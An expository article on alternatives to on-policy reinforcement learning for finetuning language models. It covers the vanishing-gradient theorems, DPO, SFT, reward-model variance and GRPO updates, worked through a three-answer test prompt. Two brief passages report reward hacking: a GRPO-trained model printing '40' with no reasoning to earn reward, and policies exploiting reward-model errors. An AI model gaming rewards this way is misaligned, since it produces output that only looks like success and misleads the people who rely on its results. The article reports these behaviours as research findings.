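# Offline and direct-preference alternatives to on-policy reinforcement learning for finetuning language models

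## The problem, the notation and a test prompt

A large language model first learns from a large body of text by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Finetuning is further training that turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions, follows instructions or solves mathematics problems. Developers can have the model write answers and reinforce the better ones, which is reinforcement learning. They can also have it imitate stored answers, giving more weight to the good ones, or train it on pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other. Many developers use several methods in turn. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the open recipe Tülu 3, which starts with imitation of about a million examples, then uses about a million preference pairs, and ends with reinforcement learning on about ten thousand prompts.

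Reinforcement learning is the compute-intensive part of finetuning, because the model has to keep generating text while it trains. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) called the usual pipeline complex and often unstable, and proposed training on preference pairs with a classification loss instead. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave a second reason to look for alternatives in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. They proved that the expected gradient for a prompt nearly vanishes when the model's likely answers all earn about the same reward, even if that reward is poor. The question here is whether the alternatives avoid this weakness, and answering it requires some notation.

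### One prompt, one answer, one reward

A language model writes token by token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For finetuning, it is usually enough to treat the whole answer as one action. Given a prompt x, the model samples an answer y, a reward function assigns the whole answer a number r(x, y), and the episode ends. This is a bandit problem, because the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model answered. In most textbook reinforcement learning examples, an action changes the situation in which the learner acts next, as when a thermostat switches on the heater and the room gets warmer. Long conversations and tool use fit the bandit description less well. The reward function may be a second model trained on human comparisons or a program that checks the result of a calculation.

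The policy π(y|x) is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model that finetuning starts from. Supervised finetuning (SFT) minimizes the cross entropy, which is the average of −log π(y|x) over a set of supplied answers.

The score of an answer is ∇ log π(y|x), the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. A small step along the score makes that answer more likely. In nearly every method that follows, the update is a weighted sum of scores, and the methods differ in which answers they include and how they weight them.

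Averaged over the policy's own answers, the score is zero. Since ∇ log π = ∇π / π, multiplying by π and summing over all answers gives

Σ_y π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0.

Probabilities sum to one, so the policy cannot make all its answers more likely at once, and the average score over its own answers is zero. The gradient of the expected reward is the average of reward times score over the policy's own answers, and policy-gradient methods follow an estimate of it. Adding a constant to every reward therefore doesn't change the true gradient, and if all answers earn the same reward, the gradient is zero.

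The cancellation depends on weighting answers by the policy's own probabilities. When the answers come from another source, such as a human author, the average score is generally not zero, so SFT can still change a model on a prompt where policy gradient barely changes it.

### The objective and its optimum

Reward alone is a risky target. A learned reward model is accurate only near the kind of text on which it was trained, and Rafailov and colleagues also point to the danger that the policy collapses onto a few high-reward answers. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

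J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it is large when the policy often gives answers that are rare under the reference. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

This objective has an exact solution. Leaving x out of the notation, J is the sum over answers of π(y) times r(y) − β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]. Taking out a factor of −β and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

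J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The denominator looks almost like a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum Z and divide by it:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Substituting this into the objective turns it into

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_opt).

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is best when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π_opt. So the best policy is π_opt, which is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the results rescaled to sum to one.

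Under the optimal policy, the odds between two answers equal their odds under the reference multiplied by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy, because the constant cancels when we divide by Z, just as it dropped out of the gradient. An answer with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability regardless of its reward. With β = 0, an optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward answers. Lambert notes that many recent runs on checkable problems use no penalty.

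Z sums over every possible answer, so it cannot be computed for a real model. The formula specifies the target policy, but training has to reach it without computing Z. Policy gradient does this by using sampled answers to increase J. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, compares two answers to the same prompt so that Z cancels. The two methods have the same target, but they may approach it at different speeds, and either may fail to reach it.

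### Where the answers come from, and which loss

Comparisons of reinforcement learning with DPO often change both the loss and the source of the answers. Reinforcement learning trains on fresh samples, while DPO, in its original form, trains on a dataset collected beforehand. If reinforcement learning performs better, we can't tell from that result alone which change was responsible.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated these by making the source of the answers adjustable. One copy of the model generates answers and another trains on them, and after every s updates the generating copy receives the trained weights. At s = 1, all answers come from the current policy, which is on-policy training (they call it online). If the generating copy never receives the trained weights, training is offline. They also ran DPO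 at s = 5, 10 and 100, the semi-online cases. The DPO loss did not have to change, because it accepts any pair of answers regardless of their source. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) likewise treats fixed datasets and answers generated by the policy as equally valid input to DPO. The on-policy algorithm in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) applies the standard DPO loss to each new batch from the current policy.

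Weighted imitation of answers has the same freedom. In rejection sampling, which Lambert describes as widely used and poorly documented, the model writes perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and SFT trains the model on the best one. The objective is a weighted likelihood of the model's own answers, with weight one for the best and zero for the rest.

| Loss | Fixed set (offline) | Resampled at intervals (semi-online) | Current policy (on-policy) |
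|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Needs a correction for the gap between old and current policy, which becomes unstable as the gap grows | PPO, with a few updates per batch of samples | GRPO, as Lanchantin and colleagues ran it |
| Weighted likelihood | SFT on stored answers, with or without reward weights | Rejection sampling, repeated in rounds | Reward as the weight: the same gradient as policy gradient |
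| Pairwise | DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues introduced it | DPO at s = 5, 10 or 100 | DPO at s = 1 |

PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) are policy-gradient methods. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt.

The weighted imitation loss in the right-hand cell of the middle row has the same gradient as the policy gradient loss. It weights the log-likelihood of an answer drawn from the current policy by that answer's reward. Differentiating with the sample and its weight held fixed gives reward times score, which is what policy gradient averages. Any weakness of policy gradient that comes from averaging over the policy's own answers must therefore also appear in this form of weighted imitation, even though it looks like supervised learning.

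Lambert reports an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues that shows why the separation is useful. They tested whether reinforcement learning leaves a model closer to its starting point than SFT does because of the source of its data or because it also lowers the probability of bad answers. The data source accounted for the whole difference, and lowering the probability of bad answers had no discernible effect. This finding concerns drift and forgetting, and may not apply to whether a model can learn a rare answer.

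Terminology varies across the field. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also separates the origin of the answers from the form of the training signal, but it counts as off-policy any answer that the current policy did not write, including replayed samples from its own earlier versions. "Offline" is narrower here and refers only to a fixed dataset. Such a dataset can still contain answers typical of the model being trained, as when Rafailov and colleagues have the reference policy write both answers of each pair. Offline answers can also come from other models. Lambert notes that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took their preferred answers from Qwen 3 32B and their rejected answers from a much smaller outside model. Unlike the reference policy, these outside models could easily supply answers that the model in training would almost never give.

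### Two meanings of variance

In most writing on reinforcement learning, "variance" refers to the noise in an estimated gradient. The true gradient is an average over all possible answers, but training estimates it from a handful, and a different handful would give a different estimate. Practitioners reduce this variance by drawing more answers per prompt or by subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward. Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the mean score is zero.

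Reward variance is a different quantity, and in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn against confusing the two. It is the variance of r(x, y) over answers y sampled from the policy for a fixed prompt x, and its square root is the reward standard deviation. The variance equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independent answers, so it measures how far apart the reward function places the answers the model is likely to give. Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of this variance but does not change it.

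Higher reward variance usually helps learning. If every sampled answer earns the same reward and the trainer subtracts the average, each estimate is exactly zero, with no noise but also no signal. Judged by noise alone, this case would look ideal. Multiplying all the rewards by ten also multiplies their standard deviation by ten, so comparing reward functions makes sense only when they share a scale.

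### The test prompt

We use one small example for every method. A prompt has three possible answers, and the model gives A with probability 0.600, B with probability 0.399 and C with probability 0.001. The reward is 0 for A and B, and 1 for C. The prompt could be a mathematics problem that the model gets wrong in one of two common ways and solves, on average, once in a thousand attempts.

Each answer has its own free logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and normalizing them. Razin and colleagues use the same kind of policy, which they call tabular, in some of their proofs. An answer's score has one component for each logit. The component for the answer's own logit is one minus the answer's probability, and the component for any other answer's logit is minus that other answer's probability.

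| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Score, in the logits of A, B and C | Probability at the optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0 | (0.400, −0.399, −0.001) | 0.026 |
| B | 0.399 | 0 | (−0.600, 0.601, −0.001) | 0.017 |
| C | 0.001 | 1 | (−0.600, −0.399, 0.999) | 0.957 |

The sum of the three scores, weighted by the starting probabilities, is zero in every logit, as it should be. The mean reward is 0.600 × 0 + 0.399 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. The reward variance is 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999, so the standard deviation is about 0.032. The best possible mean is 1, so the model's mean reward is almost as low as it can be while its rewards hardly vary, which is the situation the theorem describes.

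The last column takes the starting model as the reference policy. With β = 0.1, the factor exp(1/β) is about 22,000, which raises the probability of C from 0.1 per cent to 96 per cent. With β = 1, the factor is only 2.7 and the optimal probability of C is 0.27 per cent, so a method that left C there would have optimized the objective correctly. The optimum gives C at least half the probability only when β is below about 0.145. Failing to learn C is therefore evidence against a method only if β is small enough for the optimum to favour C.

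A real model has an astronomical number of possible answers, and its parameters are shared, so a step toward one answer also shifts others, on this prompt and on other prompts. In the example, each answer has its own free logit, so answers affect one another only through normalization. This makes the arithmetic exact, but it also prevents the example from reproducing some failures of real models.

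When β is small enough, the policy that maximizes the objective puts nearly all its probability on C, but the model starts with almost none there. Which methods can teach the model to answer C, and does someone have to show it C first?

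## Why policy gradient stalls when likely answers earn the same reward

Policy gradient averages reward times score over the policy's own answers. Write s(y) for the score of answer y and V for the policy's mean reward on the prompt. Since the scores average to zero, V can serve as a baseline:

∇V = E[r(y) s(y)] = E[(r(y) − V) s(y)] = Cov(r, s).

The gradient is therefore the covariance of reward and score. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits any covariance to the product of the two standard deviations, then gives

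‖∇V‖ ≤ SD(r) · √E‖s(y)‖².

SD(r) is the standard deviation of the reward, and the square root is the typical size of the score. The bound does not depend on the mean reward, so it is equally small whether the likely answers all succeed or all fail.

*LongRLVR* (2026) applies the covariance form to a model that must pick out the relevant passages of a long document but earns a reward only for its final answer. The gradient for picking a passage is p(1 − p) times the difference that picking it makes to the expected reward, where p is the probability of picking it. When an answer depends on several passages, picking one of them makes a difference only if the model has also picked the others. If the model rarely picks the others, the gradient for picking that one is almost zero.

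### The 2023 theorem

Razin and colleagues proved their 2023 theorem for rewards between −1 and 1 and for any model that produces its next-token probabilities with a softmax:

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 L γ SD(r)^(2/3).

L is the answer's length in tokens, and γ measures how strongly the parameters can change the next-token logits. It is the largest operator norm of the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters) over all positions and all possible beginnings of an answer.

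Their proof splits the answers by whether their reward lies within a distance c of the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, the answers outside that range have a total probability of at most SD²/c², so they contribute at most 4Lγ SD²/c² to the gradient. The remaining answers have nearly equal rewards and contribute at most 2Lγc. Setting c = SD^(2/3) makes both terms proportional to SD^(2/3), and their coefficients of 4 and 2 add up to the factor 6.

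Cauchy–Schwarz leads to a tighter bound. The proof of the theorem already contains the fact that the score of a single token is at most 2γ long, so the score of a whole answer is at most 2Lγ long. Inserting this gives

‖∇V‖ ≤ 2 L γ SD(r).

With rewards between −1 and 1, the standard deviation (SD) is at most 1, so SD is at most SD^(2/3), and the new bound is at least three times smaller than the theorem's. The exponent 2/3 therefore comes from the proof technique and doesn't describe how fast gradients really shrink. The bound's length dependence can also be reduced from L to √L, because each token's score averages to zero given the tokens before it, which makes scores at different positions uncorrelated. The 2023 paper contains neither this derivation nor the comparison. For right-or-wrong rewards, the SD is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of a correct answer, and *Goldilocks RL* (2026)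 likewise concludes that the gradient vanishes as p approaches 0 or 1.

The softmax matters because it keeps the score bounded, so a rare answer's score can't grow large enough to make up for its rarity. If the trainable parameters were the probabilities themselves, the score would be 1/π, the derivative of log π, and an answer with probability 0.001 would have a score of 1,000. Earlier theory showed that softmax policies learn slowly when they are nearly deterministic, but language models rarely are. The theorem also covers a model that spreads its probability over many different answers, as long as those answers earn about the same reward.

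PPO does not follow ∇V exactly. It takes several steps on one batch of answers, multiplies each answer's advantage (its reward minus the mean) by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and stops rewarding changes once that ratio leaves the range from 1 − δ to 1 + δ. Razin and colleagues showed that this adds one term to the bound:

‖∇V_PPO‖ ≤ 6 L γ [ SD(r)^(2/3) + (2/δ) · TV ].

TV is the total variation distance between the current policy and the policy that generated the batch, or half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is zero at the start of each batch and usually stays small, so PPO has the same problem. A similar result has been proved for the variant of PPO that uses a KL penalty instead of clipping.

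*DGRO* (2025) extends the argument to answers from an older policy. Its bound has the same exponent but uses the reward variance under the policy that produced the answers. If that policy often gives both good and bad answers, the bound doesn't force the gradient to be small, even when the model in training gives only bad ones.

Adam, the usual optimizer for reinforcement finetuning, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradient. But it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so when prompts share parameters, a prompt with a relatively small gradient still has little effect on the step. If one prompt contributes a gradient of size 1 and another contributes 0.001, the second accounts for about a thousandth of the step. If the test prompt were trained alone, with its own three logits and exact gradients, Adam would take steps of normal size however small the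 gradient was, and would soon learn C. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so the calculations below use plain gradient steps.

### The test prompt under policy gradient

Only C earns a reward on the test prompt, so only C contributes to the average of reward times score:

∇V = 0.001 × 1 × (−0.600, −0.399, 0.999) = (−0.000600, −0.000399, 0.000999).

SFT on C follows the gradient of C's log-probability. The expected policy gradient points in the same direction but is exactly one thousandth as long, because the model writes C only once in a thousand answers on average. Without a baseline, policy gradient takes the same step as SFT when the model writes C, and no step for the other 999 answers because they earn no reward.

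With a learning rate of 1, one SFT step raises the probability of C from 0.1 per cent to about 0.45 per cent. One step along the exact policy gradient raises it to about 0.10015 per cent. The KL penalty doesn't change this first step, because its gradient is zero while the policy still equals the reference policy.

| Quantity on the test prompt (L = 1, γ = 1) | Value |
|---|---|
| 2023 theorem, 6Lγ SD^(2/3) | 0.60 |
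| Cauchy–Schwarz with the largest possible score, 2Lγ SD | 0.063 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz with the typical score | 0.022 |
| Length of the policy gradient | 0.0012 |
| Length of the supervised gradient towards C | 1.23 |

All three bounds are loose here. The gradient is proportional to the probability of C, which nearly equals the reward variance, so the gradient shrinks roughly with the square of the standard deviation. A bound with exponent 1 or 2/3 guarantees a small gradient, but the gradient can be even smaller than the bound implies.

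The delay also compounds, because policy gradient speeds up only once C becomes likely. If we measure training time as the number of steps times the learning rate, and make the steps very small, raising C's probability to one half takes about 5.3 units with SFT and about 670 with policy gradient. If C started out one tenth as likely, SFT would need 6.8 units and policy gradient about 6,600.

Razin and colleagues proved this contrast for linear classifiers trained in very small steps on orthonormal inputs, assuming for simplicity that all wrong labels start out equally likely. To make the correct label the most likely one, reinforcement finetuning takes time at least on the order of 1/SD², while SFT takes at most on the order of ln(1/SD), a gap they call an exponential separation. With orthonormal inputs, training on one doesn't affect predictions for the others, so the proof doesn't capture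 how training on one prompt can help or hurt another in a real network.

### Experiments with small models

Razin and colleagues gathered evidence from language models using GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets that Ramamurthy and colleagues had assembled. They trained GPT-2 on two datasets and T5-base on the other five, using PPO with Adam for reinforcement finetuning and the datasets' reference answers for SFT. The reward was a standard text-overlap metric on six datasets and a learned sentiment classifier's score on IMDB, a collection of film reviews. They estimated each input's reward standard deviation by sampling ten answers from the starting model.

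In NarrativeQA (answering questions about a text), ToTTo (describing a table in one sentence) and CommonGen, many inputs had a low mean reward and a reward standard deviation near zero. On these inputs, the starting model often continued the text instead of doing the task, so nearly all its answers were about equally bad. The table shows correlations between an input's initial reward standard deviation and the size of the change in its mean reward during training.

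| Dataset | Train reward at the start | After PPO | After SFT | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| ToTTo | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| CommonGen | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| IWSLT 2017 | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.226 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.279 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| DailyDialog | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
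| IMDB | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

On NarrativeQA and ToTTo, PPO mostly changed the reward on inputs whose answers already differed in reward, while SFT changed it almost regardless of that variation. On IMDB, the correlation between initial reward variation and reward change was equally high for both methods, because inputs with little variation already earned a high reward and had little left to gain. A high correlation for PPO is therefore weak evidence that low variation stalls it, unless the correlation for SFT is lower. On CommonGen, the two correlations differ only slightly.

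PPO achieved a higher training reward than SFT on three of the seven datasets: IWSLT 2017, DailyDialog and IMDB. PPO tended to do worse relative to SFT on datasets that contained more inputs with a small reward standard deviation.

These results could come from a small gradient or from a badly estimated one. If the model almost never produces a good answer, the samples used to estimate the gradient may not include any, and taking more samples might help. Razin and colleagues therefore built tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the exact expected gradient. They used three classification problems: handwritten digits (MNIST) with a small feedforward network, photographs (CIFAR10) with a ResNet18, and sentence similarity (STS-B) with a small BERT model.

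During pretraining, each training example had several randomly chosen labels, so the network learned to spread its probability roughly evenly over them. In finetuning, one label per example earned a reward of 1 and every other label earned −1. The rewarded label was one of the pretraining labels for 90 per cent of the examples. For the other 10 per cent it was not, so the network gave nearly all its probability to labels that earned −1, much as the model in the test prompt does with A and B.

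Reinforcement finetuning with exact gradients learned the 90 per cent easily but failed to reach a high reward on the rest within 5,000 passes over the data. SFT quickly reached the maximum reward on both groups. The result held when wrong labels earned 0.5 instead of −1, which made the initial mean reward fairly high. Changing the learning rate did not noticeably help, and plain stochastic gradient descent did even worse than Adam. These runs had no sampling error, so better sampling alone cannot fully solve the problem.

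### Remedies that failed and one that worked

Three standard adjustments failed to improve on PPO's default settings on NarrativeQA, ToTTo or CommonGen: a higher learning rate, a higher sampling temperature and a larger entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability more evenly. On NarrativeQA, the default settings reached a training reward of 0.101, while the best result was 0.053 with a higher learning rate, 0.077 with a higher temperature and 0.080 with a larger entropy bonus.

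A higher learning rate scales every prompt's contribution equally, so flat prompts remain negligible beside the others. The effect of temperature is harder to judge because the test prompt is misleading. Sampling at temperature 2 makes each probability proportional to its square root, which raises C from 0.1 to 2.2 per cent. This works because there are only three answers, so any probability taken from A and B must go to C. In a real model, the same flattening spreads probability over an enormous number of answers, nearly all of them worthless. Razin and colleagues therefore expected higher temperatures and entropy bonuses to produce nonzero gradients that mostly point in useless directions.

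Running SFT before PPO raised the training reward from 0.101 to 0.537 on NarrativeQA, from 0.095 to 0.342 on ToTTo, and from 0.164 to 0.265 on CommonGen. Most of the NarrativeQA gain comes from SFT, which reached 0.493 alone. The comparison shows that the combination works, but it is weak evidence that SFT makes the subsequent reinforcement learning more effective.

Shortening the SFT phase gives better evidence. On NarrativeQA, Razin and colleagues cut SFT to 40 per cent of its usual steps and 1 per cent of the labelled inputs. The resulting model earned noticeably less reward than the fully supervised one, but PPO then raised it to 96 per cent of the reward reached with full SFT and PPO. The short phase also greatly reduced the number of inputs with a small reward standard deviation. Across the SFT lengths tested, PPO's gain in reward was roughly 5 to 18 times larger than without SFT.

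The same happens with the test prompt. About 3.2 units of SFT raise the probability of C from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Policy gradient then needs about 9 units to raise it to 50 per cent, compared with 670 without SFT. But SFT requires someone to supply C. In the 2023 experiments, the datasets provided reference answers, and SFT on 1 per cent of the inputs was enough, which suggests that what the model learned carried over to other prompts of the same task. Such transfer is plausible when the main failure is continuing a text instead of answering a question about it, but less clear for a mathematics problem whose solution has little in common with the others.

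Razin and colleagues (2025) also point to natural policy gradient, a remedy that in theory needs no supplied answer. It corrects each step for how sensitive the policy is to its parameters. With exact gradients on the test prompt, it would raise the logit of C relative to the others at a constant rate, and the probability of C would reach one half in 6.9 units, close to the time for SFT. For a language model, however, the method requires inverting a matrix with as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. An estimate from samples would also contain no information about C until the model had written it.

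The 2023 experiments used models that were small even for the time, and none of the rewards came from human feedback. Razin and colleagues list both as limitations. Text-overlap metrics give nearly the same low reward to all answers from a model that ignores the task, which makes policy gradient more likely to stall. A reward model trained on human comparisons might distinguish better between bad answers.

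### Reward models as teachers

The 2025 paper took up learned reward models. It also closed a gap in the theory, since a small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow. The gradient might grow quickly. Razin and colleagues showed that when reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, which prevents such rapid growth. For the expected reward on a prompt to rise by a fixed amount, training needs a time of at least

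constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3).

The average runs over all training prompts under the initial policy. The constant depends on the desired increase in reward, the KL coefficient, the answer length and the size of the Jacobian. The bound holds with or without a KL penalty, and for rewards other than the one used in training. A reward model that gives likely answers nearly the same reward therefore also delays progress on the true reward.

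This guarantee is conservative. Dividing the variance by eight only doubles the minimum time, whereas the actual time on the test prompt grows roughly in inverse proportion to the variance. Because the bound uses an average over prompts, it provides little information about a few flat prompts in an otherwise varied training set. The proof also assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. Accuracy ignores how far apart the rewards are. If the true rewards for A, B and C on the test prompt were instead 0, 0.5 and 1, the reward variance would be 0.061. A reward model that assigns 0, 0.01 and 1 ranks every pair correctly and uses the same range, but its variance is 0.001, about sixty times lower, because it hardly separates A and B, the two answers that the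 language model actually gives.

Razin and colleagues proved the general version for tabular policies. For any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which policy gradient raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one with which it does so much faster. The inaccurate model works faster because it gives one good answer a far higher reward than everything else. Even then, a rare good answer takes long to learn, and the bound on training time is proportional to one over that answer's initial probability.

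They finetuned Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, first with SFT and then with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each sampled answer's reward with the average reward of the others. They used ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, as the true reward in place of human judgement. They then trained five reward models on answer pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts whose pairs came from the initial policy (on-policy) instead of from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They also constructed a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing the true reward without changing its ranking of answers. All rewards were on the same scale.

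| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfectly accurate, compressed | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

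After one pass over the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.76 and −0.28 with the same two quantities. The average of variance and accuracy best predicted the rise in the true reward, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, and the negative values for accuracy are partly due to the compressed model, which the experimenters built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy can relate differently to progress in other sets of reward models.

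The training curves are stronger evidence than the coefficients. The perfectly accurate but compressed reward model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward directly. But with longer training on a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall, because the policy began to exploit the model's errors.

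A reward model that produces high reward variance can still fail to improve the true reward if it is inaccurate. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues paired four public reward models with several initial policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. RM-Gemma-2B produced the highest variance for every policy and the largest rise in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise accordingly. The best reward model also depended on the initial policy, since a reward function that gives clearly different rewards to one model's likely answers may give nearly equal rewards to another's.

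Multiplying all the rewards by a constant does not solve the problem. When the true gradient is small, noise may dominate the estimate, and scaling enlarges the noise as well as the gradient. In preliminary runs, scaling did not change the trends.

The follow-up paper partly addresses the limitations of the 2023 paper by showing that the effect also appears with learned reward models and larger language models. However, the largest language model in these experiments had about 3 billion parameters, and another model simulated the human judgements.

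### The alternatives that the 2023 paper named

Razin and colleagues suggested changing the objective itself as another possible remedy. They cited five recent examples but tested none of them: DPO, Quark, RAFT, ReST and the offline version of reinforcement learning from human feedback by Hu and colleagues. In their survey of related work, they also remarked, without a proof or an experiment, that value-based methods do not suffer from this form of vanishing gradient. Such methods learn to predict the reward of an answer and choose answers by that prediction, so the prediction error drives learning.

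The 2025 paper left the same question open for contrastive objectives such as DPO and for rejection sampling. It did show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and the reward model selects one, without any training. This is because the selection depends only on how the answers rank, not on the distance between their rewards. But the method can select only from answers the model has written, and on the test prompt, C appears in about 1.6 per cent of batches of 16 answers.

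In these experiments, SFT used a different loss from PPO and also trained on answers that the model would almost never have written. Its success therefore does not show whether changing the loss alone would be enough.

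## Same-reward groups in current on-policy training, and the remedies

Much recent finetuning on mathematics and code uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and usually returns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. GRPO has largely replaced PPO in RLVR. GRPO compares the answers to a prompt only with one another, so a group in which every answer is wrong adds no reward signal to the update.

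### One GRPO update

For each prompt, the trainer samples G answers from the current policy, often 8 or 16, and checks them. It subtracts the group's mean reward μ from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation σ. The result is the advantage of answer i:

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ.

The trainer multiplies each answer's score by its advantage and averages over the group. Like PPO, GRPO also clips large probability ratios when it reuses a batch and can add a KL penalty. The following derivation omits both.

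Suppose k of the G answers are right, with k neither 0 nor G. Then μ = k/G and σ = √(k(G − k))/G. A right answer has the advantage (G − k)/(Gσ), and a wrong one has −k/(Gσ). If s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the mean scores of the right and wrong answers, the update is

g = (1/G) · [k · (G − k)/(Gσ) · s̄₊ − (G − k) · k/(Gσ) · s̄₋]

= k(G − k)/(G²σ) · (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

= σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋).

The last step holds because k(G − k)/G² equals σ². Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call this the group-standard-deviation identity, which is exact for any group size and model. They describe σ as the length of the update, though the length also depends on how far apart the two mean scores are.

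If the trainer skips the division, the factor becomes σ². Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") makes this change among others. RLOO, which Razin and colleagues used in their 2025 experiments, gives the same update multiplied by G/(G − 1), a constant that the learning rate can absorb.

In a group of eight with four right answers, the factor is 0.50 with the division and 0.25 without it. With one right answer, it is 0.33 or 0.11. With no right answers, it is zero either way, because all the numerators are zero and implementations set the advantages to zero. Normalization therefore strengthens a weak signal when rewards differ, but doesn't help when they are all the same.

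Larger groups do not change this. As G grows, σ approaches the standard deviation of the reward under the policy. The average GRPO update then approaches that standard deviation times the difference between the expected scores of right and wrong answers, while the true gradient is the variance times the same difference. Both shrink to zero as right answers become rarer, but the GRPO update shrinks more slowly.

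Dividing by σ can also strengthen a misleading signal. If one answer in eight is right, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38, but the right answer may be a lucky guess. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a GRPO run that trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single hard geometry problem. The model earned the reward by printing the number 40 without any reasoning. Over 58 steps, its average answer shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test set, fell from 65.0 to 48.4 per cent. Learned reward models carry a similar risk. They rarely produce exact ties, but when rewards are nearly equal, dividing by the tiny σ inflates differences that may only be the reward model's errors.

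### How often groups are unanimous

A small expected gradient and a unanimous group are different problems, though they often occur together. The expected gradient depends on the policy, but a group can be unanimous by chance. If a model solves a prompt half the time, its expected gradient is large, yet on average one in every 128 groups of eight answers will all earn the same reward. The next group will almost certainly be mixed, so little training signal is lost.

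When the model answers correctly with probability p, a group is unanimous with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

On the test prompt, p is 0.001, so eight answers all earn the same reward with probability 0.999⁸, or 99.2 per cent. The group may well contain both A and B, but they earn the same reward. If C appears once, GRPO takes a step of length about 0.41, a third of the length of the supervised gradient. Averaged over all groups, the update has length 0.0033, three times the 0.0011 it would have without normalization. The model still has to write C first, which takes 125 passes over the data on average if the trainer visits the prompt once per pass.

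The table gives the probability of a unanimous group for three prompts, along with Bay and Yearick's estimate for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems.

| Group size | Test prompt (p = 0.1%) | p = 5% | p = 50% | Big-Math estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.6% | 81% | 12.5% | 59% |
| 8 | 99.2% | 66% | 0.8% | 44% |
| 16 | 98.4% | 44% | below 0.01% | 32% |
| 32 | 96.8% | 19% | below 0.01% | 23% |
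| 64 | 93.8% | 4% | below 0.01% | 17% |

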